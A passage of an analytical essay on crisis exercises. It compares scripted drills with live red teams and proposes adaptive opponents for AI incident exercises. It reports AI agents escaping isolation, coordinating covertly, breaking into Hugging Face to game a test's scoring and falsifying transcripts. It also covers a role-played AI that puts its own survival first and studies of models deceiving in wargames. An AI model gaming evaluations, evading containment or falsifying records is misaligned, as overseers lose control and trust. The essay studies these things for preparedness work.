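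Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence about how officials would react than four runs might suggest, although the fourth run had only officials and many of the same concerns came up in every run.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with players who can, for example, attribute the attack quickly or consult a ready-made playbook. A script would suit this well because the organisers could keep the story the same, change one capability and see how the players' decisions change, though not whether those decisions would defeat the agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*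 (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) report on RAND exercises that applied the format to other subjects. Players in Viral Uplift proposed measures including better biological surveillance and early warning.

An exercise in Washington in April 2025 came closer to having an opponent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then hints that China might have achieved AGI. Some participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China. A person playing China can refuse an offer or exploit a distraction, which the China in RAND's script could not. But the institute does not describe what the China players did or whether their choices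 changed later events. One attendee said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a crisis.

### CISA's exercises and its playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started earlier than RAND and took on a narrower task. On 13 June 2024 it gathered more than 50 AI experts to respond to a simulated cyber incident in a system that uses AI. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), calls this the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector. That must mean the first on AI, since private organisations had already taken part in Crimson Contagion.

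According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to see how companies handle an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and what information companies and governments could usefully share. CISA does not mention anyone playing the attacker, but that hardly matters for these questions, because a scripted drill can test whether a company knows whom to call and what it may disclose.

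CISA followed up on its first exercise much better than Britain did on Exercise Alice. It used the lessons to write a playbook and tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information.

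The playbook's main limit is that sharing information is voluntary. A company that fears a lawsuit or a fall in its share price may say nothing. The exercises tested this poorly, because companies willing to attend are probably among the most willing to share. Two years later, the European officials in the FlowGPT exercise were still worried about depending on what developers chose to tell them. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

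### Executives, lawmakers and finance ministers

The other exercises of 2026 had senior participants, but their organisers have published less about them. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon on 27 April for 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. Participants had to identify existing AI tools that would give the defenders an advantage.

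The scenario described an adaptive attacker, but the Army's account doesn't mention anyone playing one. This matters more here than in CISA's exercises because companies that sell defensive tools were advising on which tools would work, and no attacker was there to test their advice. The head of the Army's cyber command noted 19 points for improvement and, to the Army's credit, none was a specific product. The Army plans to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, which could provide the missing test if a red team attacks them.

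In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives took part in an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The coverage calls the event both a "war game" and a "tabletop exercise", and neither term indicates whether anyone played China and could respond to the lawmakers' moves.

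In October, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning includes some red-teaming of worst cases, but it focuses on briefing members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. Because this planning is mainly for the political aftermath, it is little evidence of whether the companies could stop the attack.

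In October, the G7 finance ministers approved exercises of their own. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, writes that these will simulate AI-driven attacks on the financial system and test how the authorities respond. Officials will use the results to revise their crisis handbooks, and private banks may join some scenarios. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had set no date. The official communiqué, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer and referred to discussing how to strengthen "collective preparation".

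The G7's cyber experts completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across its member countries on 18 May 2026. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, argued in a statement (Bank of Canada, 2026) that countries cannot deal with cyberthreats alone and need such exercises to align their preparations.

The G7 has not announced whether the new exercises will have a red team, and for some purposes they may not need one. Colliander reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that banks can no longer assume their defences will hold against AI-driven attacks. A scripted drill can start with those defences already breached and test how quickly banks and regulators restore payments. A script is less adequate if the attacker is still inside the network and goes after the backups.

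### The gaps that recur

The two RAND exercises have the most detailed published results, and they agree on most of what was missing.

| Gap | RAND Europe, 2026 | Robot Insurgency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed threshold for a crisis | Officials debated whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem | Less of an issue, with 26 people dead, but players wanted a response plan and rules of engagement |
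| Dependence on companies' information | The government knew what the developer chose to share | The government would need data from the owners of affected networks |
| No independent technical assessment | No trusted way to check the developer's view of the risks | No way to analyse an AI model quickly, and most of the talent in private companies |
| Slow international contact | Negotiations too slow to help during the crisis | Players in every run thought cooperation with China vital and wanted a channel ready beforehand |

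Both exercises used RAND's method, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. In the American series, the organisers set out to learn which capabilities players wished they had and which playbooks someone needed to write, and a group asked those questions about a catastrophe will nearly always produce a list. But the players came from four countries and faced different scenarios, and CISA had independently chosen information sharing as its subject in 2024. The exercises are decent evidence that people in and around government feel unprepared in these four ways, but much weaker evidence about which gap would do the most damage in a real attack.

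Some of the gaps could also have been found without an exercise. A minister can ask whether the country has an agreed threshold for an AI emergency. The exercise gave participants a sense of the problems that arise without one, and senior people who have experienced those problems may be more willing to fix them.

### Why the organisers wrote scripts

The organisers had good reasons for their choice. Senior people have little time, so Smith and colleagues designed a two-hour session that requires no preparation. Even so, they scheduled runs only when they were confident of getting at least ten players. A free opponent would be hard to fit into two hours, because it needs rules, someone to judge results and enough turns for each side to react to the other.

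Many participants were also new to the subject. RAND Europe wanted to help senior officials engage with AI risks in a practical way, and the Institute for Security and Technology presented its research before play began. Someone who has just learned what an open-weight model is will probably get more from a clear story than from a contest with a skilled red team. This is a strong reason to script a first session, but it weakens each time the same people return.

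Scripts also make sessions comparable. RAND was able to look for issues that recurred across its American runs because each group had faced nearly the same crisis, though the organisers made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. If a red team had attacked the power grid in one run and the banks in another, it would have been harder to tell whether two groups disagreed because of who was in them or because they had faced different attacks.

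### What an attacker might have done about it

None of the published designs could show whether an attacker who saw the response would defeat it, which leaves doubts about the remedies the players asked for. A threshold for declaring a national crisis would have saved the European officials a long argument, but an attacker who learned or guessed the threshold could keep each attack just below it, and the government might then respond later than it would have without one. Targeted warnings have a similar weakness, because criminals may read them and learn which systems the government thinks are vulnerable.

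In Robot Insurgency, the players wanted to identify the attacker quickly. The scripted agents left the evidence ambiguous, but a clever opponent would have forged evidence. False traces pointing to China could have pushed the committee towards mobilisation and ruined the cooperation it would need a week later. Faster attribution might have made this worse if analysts under pressure to name a culprit had accepted the forgery. The players also wanted to isolate infected data centres, but agents that could read the players' messages might have copied themselves elsewhere before the order went out.

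Besides attackers, the two exercises lacked players for the AI developer and foreign governments, so they could not show how a company or government with its own interests would respond. The European officials feared that FlowGPT's developer would give them a biased account of its model's risks, but they did not face a developer that had lawyers and investors and could threaten to move abroad. The American players worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, but also wanted China's help.

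## What the two kinds of exercise reveal, and how good the evidence is

The seven cases differ in how freely the opponent could act, who ruled on results and who stood to gain or lose from them.

| Case | Who chose the opponent's moves | Could the opponent adapt? | Who ruled on results | Who had a stake in the result | What it exposed | What it could not expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | The organisers, beforehand | No | The organisers | The organisers, who wanted to alarm officials | Disputed powers, too little vaccine | What the attacker would do next |
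| Pandemic exercises | The organisers, as the course of a disease | No | The organisers | The departments that had written the plans | Missing equipment, confusion over who led | Whether early containment could work |
| Topgun and the National Training Center | The opposing force | Yes | Instruments, instructors and observers | The visiting crews and units | Tactics that fail against a skilled enemy | How a unit would fare against a different enemy |
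| Millennium Challenge | The red team, then increasingly the organisers | At first | The control cell | The command that had developed the ideas | A headquarters that could not predict its enemy | Whether the ideas would win a war |
| Nuclear plants | Inspectors, with detail from the mock attackers | Within an approved plan | Inspectors | The plants' owners | Exposed guard posts, flaws in defence plans | An attack by a larger force or without notice |
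| Locked Shields | The red team, within a campaign plan | In its methods | Software and human graders | The competing nations | Self-inflicted downtime, poor coordination | An intrusion that lasts for months |
| AI incident exercises | The organisers, in nearly every case | Rarely, if ever | Usually nobody | Governments, researchers and AI companies | No agreed threshold for a crisis, reliance on developers' information | Whether an attacker would defeat the response |

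Scripted drills tend to expose missing stocks, unclear authority and poor contact between organisations. A script creates a demand, such as for ventilators in a dozen states at once, and the players must find out who holds the stock, who may release it and whom to ask. The same problems would arise whether the demand came from a virus, a terrorist or a storm, so nobody needs to play an enemy. Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found gaps of this kind, including poor planning for a surge of patients and extra communication problems in larger and more diverse communities.

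Free opponents tend to expose weaknesses that depend on what the other side does, such as false assumptions, predictable habits and defences that fail once someone has studied them. A landing plan that assumes a passive enemy works in every unopposed exercise, as the Marines found in 1982 when an opposing force was finally free to resist a landing.

The contrast is probably weaker than the table suggests, because organisers choose a format to suit what they want to find out. Officials who want to know who is in charge hold a tabletop exercise, while an army that doubts its tactics tests a brigade against an opposing force. A cabinet would probably still argue about its legal powers if a person were choosing the terrorists' moves during the exercise.

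Several results also don't fit this pattern. Locked Shields has live attackers, but many of the failures come from poor coordination and from defenders breaking their own services. The mock attacks on nuclear plants have exposed missing barriers and badly placed guard posts, which are partly equipment problems. Robot Insurgency was scripted, yet its players discovered for themselves that their possible responses were incompatible. The British pandemic scripts didn't expose the most important false assumption, that containment would fail, because their writers shared it.

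### Do exercises improve real responses?

Studies of training often use Kirkpatrick's four-level scale, which covers whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the results improved. Patients in a real disaster benefit only from the last two, which researchers have measured least.

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Health workers left exercises more confident and with better knowledge of plans and procedures. It was unclear whether these gains lasted or improved a real response. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, found 20 studies of full-scale exercises. Fifteen measured learning, by individuals or by whole response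 systems, and seven asked participants for their reactions. Only one measured what responders did and how many patients died in a real incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise.

The quality of the research has not improved much since. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies relevant to designing such exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and only two gave adequate information on every point in the reviewers' quality check. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, reviewed 29 papers, in which questionnaires were among the most common measures. They have "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool, but their call for more rigorous evaluation suggests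 that the evidence is less certain than that. Cyber exercises have a similar problem. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that organisers routinely hand out questionnaires afterwards but typically haven't checked that the questions measure what they are meant to.

The best-documented real test came in Manchester. In March 2017 the city's health services held Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, and a week later Exercise Socrates, in which staff practised distributing and treating 187 simulated casualties in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, all but seven of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not.

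The two groups gave similar ratings on 17 of 18 questions, including how well they themselves had performed. On the other question, those who had exercised rated their own training clearly higher (3.61 against 3.06). Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, even among 18 questions. When asked directly whether the exercise had helped, 24 of the 28 respondents who had been at Socrates said yes, compared with five of the 13 who had been at Elsa.

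Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them strong objective evidence that the exercises improved the response. People in the survey rated themselves, and only 13 of the 108 who attended Elsa took part. The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. Managers used the region's new, unfinished plan for sharing casualties among hospitals that night because Socrates had given them confidence in it. One clinician kept operating-theatre space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise. Staff who had missed the exercises also benefited from working beside colleagues who had attended, which may be why the two groups rated the response so similarly. The study is decent evidence for rehearsing a plan shortly before using it, but it has little bearing on exercises against thinking opponents, because the hospitals were practising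 how to treat the wounded.

Confidence is still useful, because a nurse who has met the other people in the control room will probably hesitate less. But it can rise without a gain in knowledge. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes a two-hour session for 18 trainee doctors that significantly raised their confidence but not their medical knowledge scores. About 13 people answered the second survey, so the test could have missed a modest improvement in knowledge.

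Participants can also misjudge what has trained them. Estock, Baughman and colleagues (2008), in *Fidelity requirements for effective training*, randomly assigned 43 F-16 pilots to 17 practice missions in either a simulator with an all-round view or a cheaper one with a much narrower view. On a scale of one to five, pilots rated the more expensive simulator 3.26 for teaching them to keep formation and the cheaper one 1.67. But on identical test missions flown before and after the training, the two groups' improvement differed significantly on only one of six measures. The sample was too small to rule out moderate differences on the others, but the pilots' ratings had suggested a large one. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, similarly found that the cheap format used for Socrates can produce many of the same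 learning benefits as a full-scale health drill. A Marine officer's praise for free play, or a minister's for a gripping tabletop, is therefore weak evidence about which kind of exercise works better.

Showing that organisations learn is harder still. Verheul, Dückers and colleagues (2018), in *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents*, compared 32 evaluation reports on Dutch hospitals' crisis teams from two points in time. The number of points for improvement fell in six categories, rose in six and stayed the same in two, so the researchers could not establish that the teams had learned anything. The measure is ambiguous, though, because a stricter evaluator or a harder scenario would also lengthen the list of improvements needed. Rouse (2023), in *Crisis Exercises*, describes an official digest of lessons from 24 British exercises and incidents. Problems with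 communication and with knowing what was going on recurred in it for more than 13 years. Rouse, whose company sells exercises, takes this as a sign that many exercises fail, but it may also mean that communication is hard in every crisis.

There is even less evidence on whether a thinking opponent trains people better than a fixed one. All 20 studies in the review by Pek and colleagues were observational, and only four concerned terrorists or gunmen. Research on computer-based training offers some hints. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) cites earlier work in which opponents that adjusted to a player's performance improved engagement and learning. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) summarises more mixed results for training that adjusts to the learner, including a comparison of surgical trainers that found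 no significant difference. But such software adjusts to teach the learner, not to beat them as an enemy would. Among the seven cases, the comparison of the Navy's and Air Force's records over Vietnam is still the closest to a controlled test of a free opponent, but it cannot separate the opponent's effect from that of the rest of the Topgun course.

### Two defeats in 33

Even exercises with a clear winner produce few results, so estimates of how often defenders lose are imprecise. In 2025 the guards at American nuclear sites lost two of 33 mock attacks, or about 6%. If every exercise carried the same risk of defeat and none affected another, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true loss rates consistent with this result, would run from 0.7% to 20%.

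The NRC describes the number of defeats as stable since 2018, and the average was one a year. If the underlying rate doubled, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no more than two defeats in the following year, so a single year's count is a poor way to detect such an increase. The combined count for eight years is more informative. Assuming about 33 exercises a year, there were eight defeats in 264 exercises, or 3%, with an interval from about 1% to 6%.

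The numbers are close to useless for judging a single plant. A plant that would lose half of all such attacks has a one in four chance of winning both exercises in an inspection. In April 2026 the commissioners decided to hold only one exercise per inspection, which gives the same plant a one in two chance of passing.

These calculations account only for chance. Two exercises at the same plant test the same defence plan, so they are not fully independent. Inspectors also target weak points, so 6% is not the failure rate against an average attack. The NRC calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation of a plant's defences short of an actual attack, which may well be true, but their realism doesn't make up for the small sample.

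A pass also depends on who attacked. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a defence has an even chance of containing a serious flaw. A good red team finds and exploits the flaw four times in five, a poor one only once in five, and neither can beat a sound defence. The chance that the flaw is there after the defenders have won is then:

Good red team: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

Poor red team: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

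The defenders have learned almost nothing from beating the poor team, whereas a loss to either team would have revealed the flaw. For the same reason, the nuclear plants' defeats by untrained attackers in the 1990s were more informative than their victories. Today's mock attackers lose nearly everywhere, but the totals alone don't show whether the plants are strong or the attackers are weak. Locked Shields is a better check because the same red team attacks every blue team. If it breaks into most of them, a blue team that keeps it out has probably defended well.

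Having only a few games matters less when the aim is to discover a weakness rather than estimate how often it will cause a defeat. A single game can show planners something they would never have thought of, as the red team's one surprise attack did in Millennium Challenge.

### Sponsors, umpires and house opponents

Whoever picks the scenario can strongly influence the result. Dark Winter used a rate of spread at the top of the published range, which suited an exercise meant to alarm. Sponsors may also want an easy success. Nitin Natarajan, a former federal official, writes in DomPrep's *Exercise Because of Want, Not Because of Need* that some elected officials and press staff are so afraid of "failing" that they refuse to push their systems to breaking point. Natarajan also warns against unwinnable scenarios, because frustrated players give up. Sponsors can influence the result of a free-play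 exercise too if they set the red team's limits, as Millennium Challenge showed.

Scripted drills depend on judgement as much as free play does, though it is harder to see. The usual objection to free play is that an umpire's opinion decides who wins. War gamers' oldest reply is Verdy's, that umpires should explain their rulings, which lets players dispute them. Fixed rules still involve judgement, because somebody has to write them. In a scripted drill, a writer who decides beforehand how many people will be ill on day six has also decided the effect of whatever policy the players choose on day one.

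Both kinds of exercise can make people overconfident. A staff may follow its script to the planned victory, and a guard force that beats the attacker described in the regulations may assume it could beat others. Most of the research cannot detect this harm because it counts higher confidence as a success, even when that confidence is misplaced. Regular defeats, like those at Fort Irwin, partly correct the overconfidence.

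Units that train repeatedly against one opponent may learn mainly how to beat that opponent. This helps when the training opponent closely resembles the real one, as at Topgun, whose graduates faced the MiGs within about three years, but it is a weakness when the real enemy is unknown or keeps changing. The Marines' Basic School avoids a permanent opposing team by having the two halves of each class fight each other, although both halves have had the same teachers.

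## How to put a thinking opponent into an AI incident exercise

The opponent in an AI incident can be a criminal gang or a state that uses AI, or an AI system pursuing its own aims. Organisers need to decide which before they recruit a red team. Police investigators know a good deal about how extortionists choose victims and when they give up, so they can play a gang fairly well. Hardly anyone has watched an AI system pursue its own aims for days, so whoever plays one has to guess much more.

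Some AI incidents have no opponent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental loss of control, such as when many systems interact too fast for anyone to oversee them. An accident calls for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on a stock exchange, while an adversary calls for a planned series of escalating measures because it adapts.

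An exercise about an accident should have no red team. A script can start the failure at a set time, and evaluators can measure how long the operators take to find the cut-off. Adding an enemy would teach the operators to look for a culprit first. For example, the ten Viral Uplift exercises that Shenk and colleagues ran for 119 participants included the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, a scenario that needs no opposing player.

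### The break-in at Hugging Face

Gruetzemacher accepts that accidental and adversarial cases can overlap, and the best-documented real incident involved both. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

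OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were silent and had no known aims, whereas the real agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about cheating on a test. A scriptwriter would probably have given them a grander motive than that. The real agents also divided the work. One gave out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

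Within hours the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers, but they acted on the mistaken belief that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents went on coordinating after they had found the answers. A person playing an AI system as a flawless strategist would not reproduce this kind of behaviour.

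Turns that represent a few hours or a day would suit an opponent like these agents better than longer ones. The agents began using their main message board on the evening of 8 July, started the attack on 11 July and had mostly gone quiet by the end of 13 July. In Robot Insurgency a week passed between the two meetings, so the committee would have missed nearly all of this activity.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Redwood Research notes that agents had used such boards without permission during training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. Both were outside the scope of the investigation. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only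 on a small scale. Organisers could copy this by giving the defenders partly falsified logs.

### A person who plays the AI

The simplest way to supply an opponent is to ask someone to play it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, does this in its tabletop exercise. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

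A dice roll determined the AI's values. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Rolling for values is a good idea because it keeps the player from always acting out the villain they already had in mind, although somebody still has to write the list of possible values.

The organisers of Adler's session took the pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, but the players chose their own actions. The person playing the AI could respond to the president's decisions, which RAND's scripted agents could not do. A human opponent can also explain in the debrief why they ignored one weakness and used another, and that explanation is often more useful to the defenders than the result.

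### Language models in the opponent's chair

A language model can play the opponent for hours without tiring, and the organisers can restart it from the same position. The early research was discouraging. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) had models play the leaders of two fictional countries, each stating its plan without seeing the other's. The paper ran every pairing of hawks and doves 20 times to test whether the assigned characters affected how often war broke out.

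*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested on a larger scale whether models could play different characters, and found that they could not. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the figure was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An organiser who asked one of these models to play a reckless gang and then a cautious one would have got much the same opponent both times. The first move didn't affect the second in this game, so the study could not show whether the models adapt.

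Another game from 2024, by Rivera and colleagues, had one model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models tested tended to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the game with one small model and changed the instructions. When they told the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted, the average escalation score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. This added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

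Elbaum and Panter present this as reassuring for governments that use models as advisers. In an exercise it is a risk, because whoever writes the instructions can make the enemy much milder without the players noticing, so the full instructions belong in the after-action report.

The models of 2026 are much better at deceiving an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises, for 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude kept to its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. These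 are small numbers, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Payne's models had a serious weakness as training opponents. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions for conceding or withdrawing. Real extortionists sometimes settle for less or walk away, so a cabinet would learn little about negotiating from an opponent that never does either.

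Models are also inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, asking each version of each question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. A model playing the opponent could therefore respond differently to two cabinets that make the same decisions, which does no harm in training but spoils any comparison between the cabinets. The benchmark used single multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how consistent a model would be over a whole game.

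Newer models have overtaken all of these and may behave differently. An organiser should play a few trial games against the current model to find out whether it ever gives in and how much its moves vary. For now, I would not let a model command the red team in a cabinet exercise.

 A model is probably more useful as an assistant to human players, who can ask it for ten possible moves and pick one.

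### AI agents on a training network

AI agents can also attack real software inside a closed network, as the human red team does in Locked Shields. Results from 2026 are mixed. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving from machine to machine inside a network. Some worked alone, some made a plan first and some followed an expert's plan, but all failed often, partly because they issued faulty commands and mishandled passwords.

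*AgentCyberRange* (2026), published a month later, found that leading systems could complete "a non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks. The systems moved through networks built to resemble a company's and found weaknesses that were not part of the benchmark. The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that agents can be formidable attackers, but it involved hundreds of them working together, far more than most organisers could afford.

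Exercise organisers could borrow a design from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). The researchers first ran their AI attacker on undefended networks, where it compromised every machine. They then compared its performance on other networks with and without AI defenders. Organisers could check whether their own attacker is any good by first running it on an undefended copy of the exercise network. If it can't get in there, a successful defence in the exercise proves very little.

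Tung and colleagues' AEGIS system is more modest. With full access to the network, it uses language models to work out attack paths for a human red team before an exercise. This could save a lot of planning time, but an AI-written attack path fixed beforehand is still a script.

OpenAI's agents reached a real company from an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Anyone who uses agents as a red team therefore needs a network with no route to the outside, and someone who isn't playing and can shut everything down. A cabinet exercise doesn't need live attacks, because its organisers could run the agents on a copy of a hospital network a week earlier and use the results to decide what an attack on hospitals would achieve.

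### Rules for the red team

The red team's instructions should begin with a goal, which the cabinet should not know. A gang wants to be paid and to stay out of prison, so collecting a certain sum without revealing who its members are is a better goal than "cause as much damage as possible". It gives the red team a reason to stop, bargain or leave. If the red team is playing an AI system, the organisers can write several goals, including trivial ones like getting a passing score, and pick one at random.

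The organisers should also limit the red team's resources, so that it has to choose between actions. They should give it a fixed number of points each turn, such as three, and decide how many points each kind of action uses. They also need to decide what the red team knows. It can hear any public announcement, but it should learn of a private cabinet decision only if it has used points on spying. This would let a rogue AI read the government's messages, which RAND's players feared but which could not happen under the script.

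Each side should commit to its moves in writing before seeing the other's, as in Payne's games. The control cell then tells each side only what it could realistically find out.

Decisions in the exercise should also take as long as they would in reality. *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026), a post by SpecterOps, which sells red-team services, describes clients who spotted the company's red team's traffic but needed 24 to 48 hours to block the web domain it was using. By then the red team had moved to another. One client blocked an entire cloud storage service and had to reverse the decision because it disrupted too much of the business. Umpires should hold the government responsible for this kind of damage from its own response, as well as for the damage the attacker causes.

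AI umpires ruled more consistently in one test when they started from the rulebook's odds. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had each umpire rule twice on 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in, keeping the dice rolls fixed. Umpires that started from the rulebook's odds and adjusted them changed 3% to 6% of outcomes the second time, while those that set the odds by judgement alone changed 14% to 16%.

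A cabinet exercise may depend on only three rulings. If each would change with a probability of 5% or 15%, and the rulings are independent, the chance that at least one would come out differently is:

Adjusted from written odds: 1 − 0.95³ = 14%

Judgement alone: 1 − 0.85³ = 39%

Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these models, and Epstein measured the consistency of the rulings, not their accuracy. Still, writing down the odds beforehand takes little effort. Epstein also describes a method for panels: members write their odds separately, reveal them together and take the median, so that the most senior person can't sway the rest.

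When the control cell has to overrule the red team, as it sometimes will, it should record at the time what red wanted to do, who stopped it, why, and what would probably have happened otherwise. There is no such record for Millennium Challenge, so nobody can now tell why its organisers refused to let red use its chemical weapons.

If the red team wins in the first hour, the organisers should record that result before they restore the defenders for a second run, and then report both results.

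Finally, nobody whose plan or product is under test should choose or pay the red team, as the long argument over the mock attackers at nuclear plants shows. This is difficult for AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Staff from a competitor, a university or a government testing body could play instead. Even careful outsiders depend on companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

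### A cabinet exercise, reworked

RAND Europe's two-turn exercise needs few changes to include an opponent. The hypothetical version below keeps FlowGPT, the first wave of criminal attacks and a foreign company's release of an open-weight rival, which happens whatever the cabinet does. The red team decides whether the criminals use that model.

Fifteen officials play the cabinet. Three people form the red team: an investigator of organised crime, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) and a specialist in AI models. One person plays FlowGPT's developer and another plays foreign governments. The control cell has a director, three umpires and a recorder, which makes 25 people in all.

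| Time | Cabinet | Red team and control cell |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Not yet present | Red writes its opening plan, and control checks it against the rules |
| 09:30 | Briefing on the crisis and the roles | Red stays in a separate room |
| 09:50 | Turn one: up to three written decisions | The developer and foreign governments answer the cabinet's calls |
| 10:40 | Break | Red learns what the criminals could know and writes its reply, and the umpires rule |
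| 11:10 | Turn two, a few days later: results and new decisions | Red may make one more move halfway through |
| 12:00 | Second run: the cabinet changes one decision from turn one | Red replies again, and the umpires rule at once |
| 12:30 | Joint debrief until 13:00 | Red explains its plan, and the recorder reads out every overruling |

Shamir and colleagues report that officials debated whether to restrict access to the model, how to protect critical infrastructure, and whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. The organisers can prepare a reply from red to each of these decisions, and red has three points to spend.

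| Cabinet's choice | Red team's reply | Cost to red | What the cabinet hears in turn two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the developer restrict FlowGPT | Switch to the open-weight rival | Two points and a few quiet days | The attacks stop, then resume, and the developer reports no misuse |
| Protect the power grid and hospitals first | Attack local councils and payroll companies | One point, and smaller ransoms | The power stays on, but thousands of people go unpaid |
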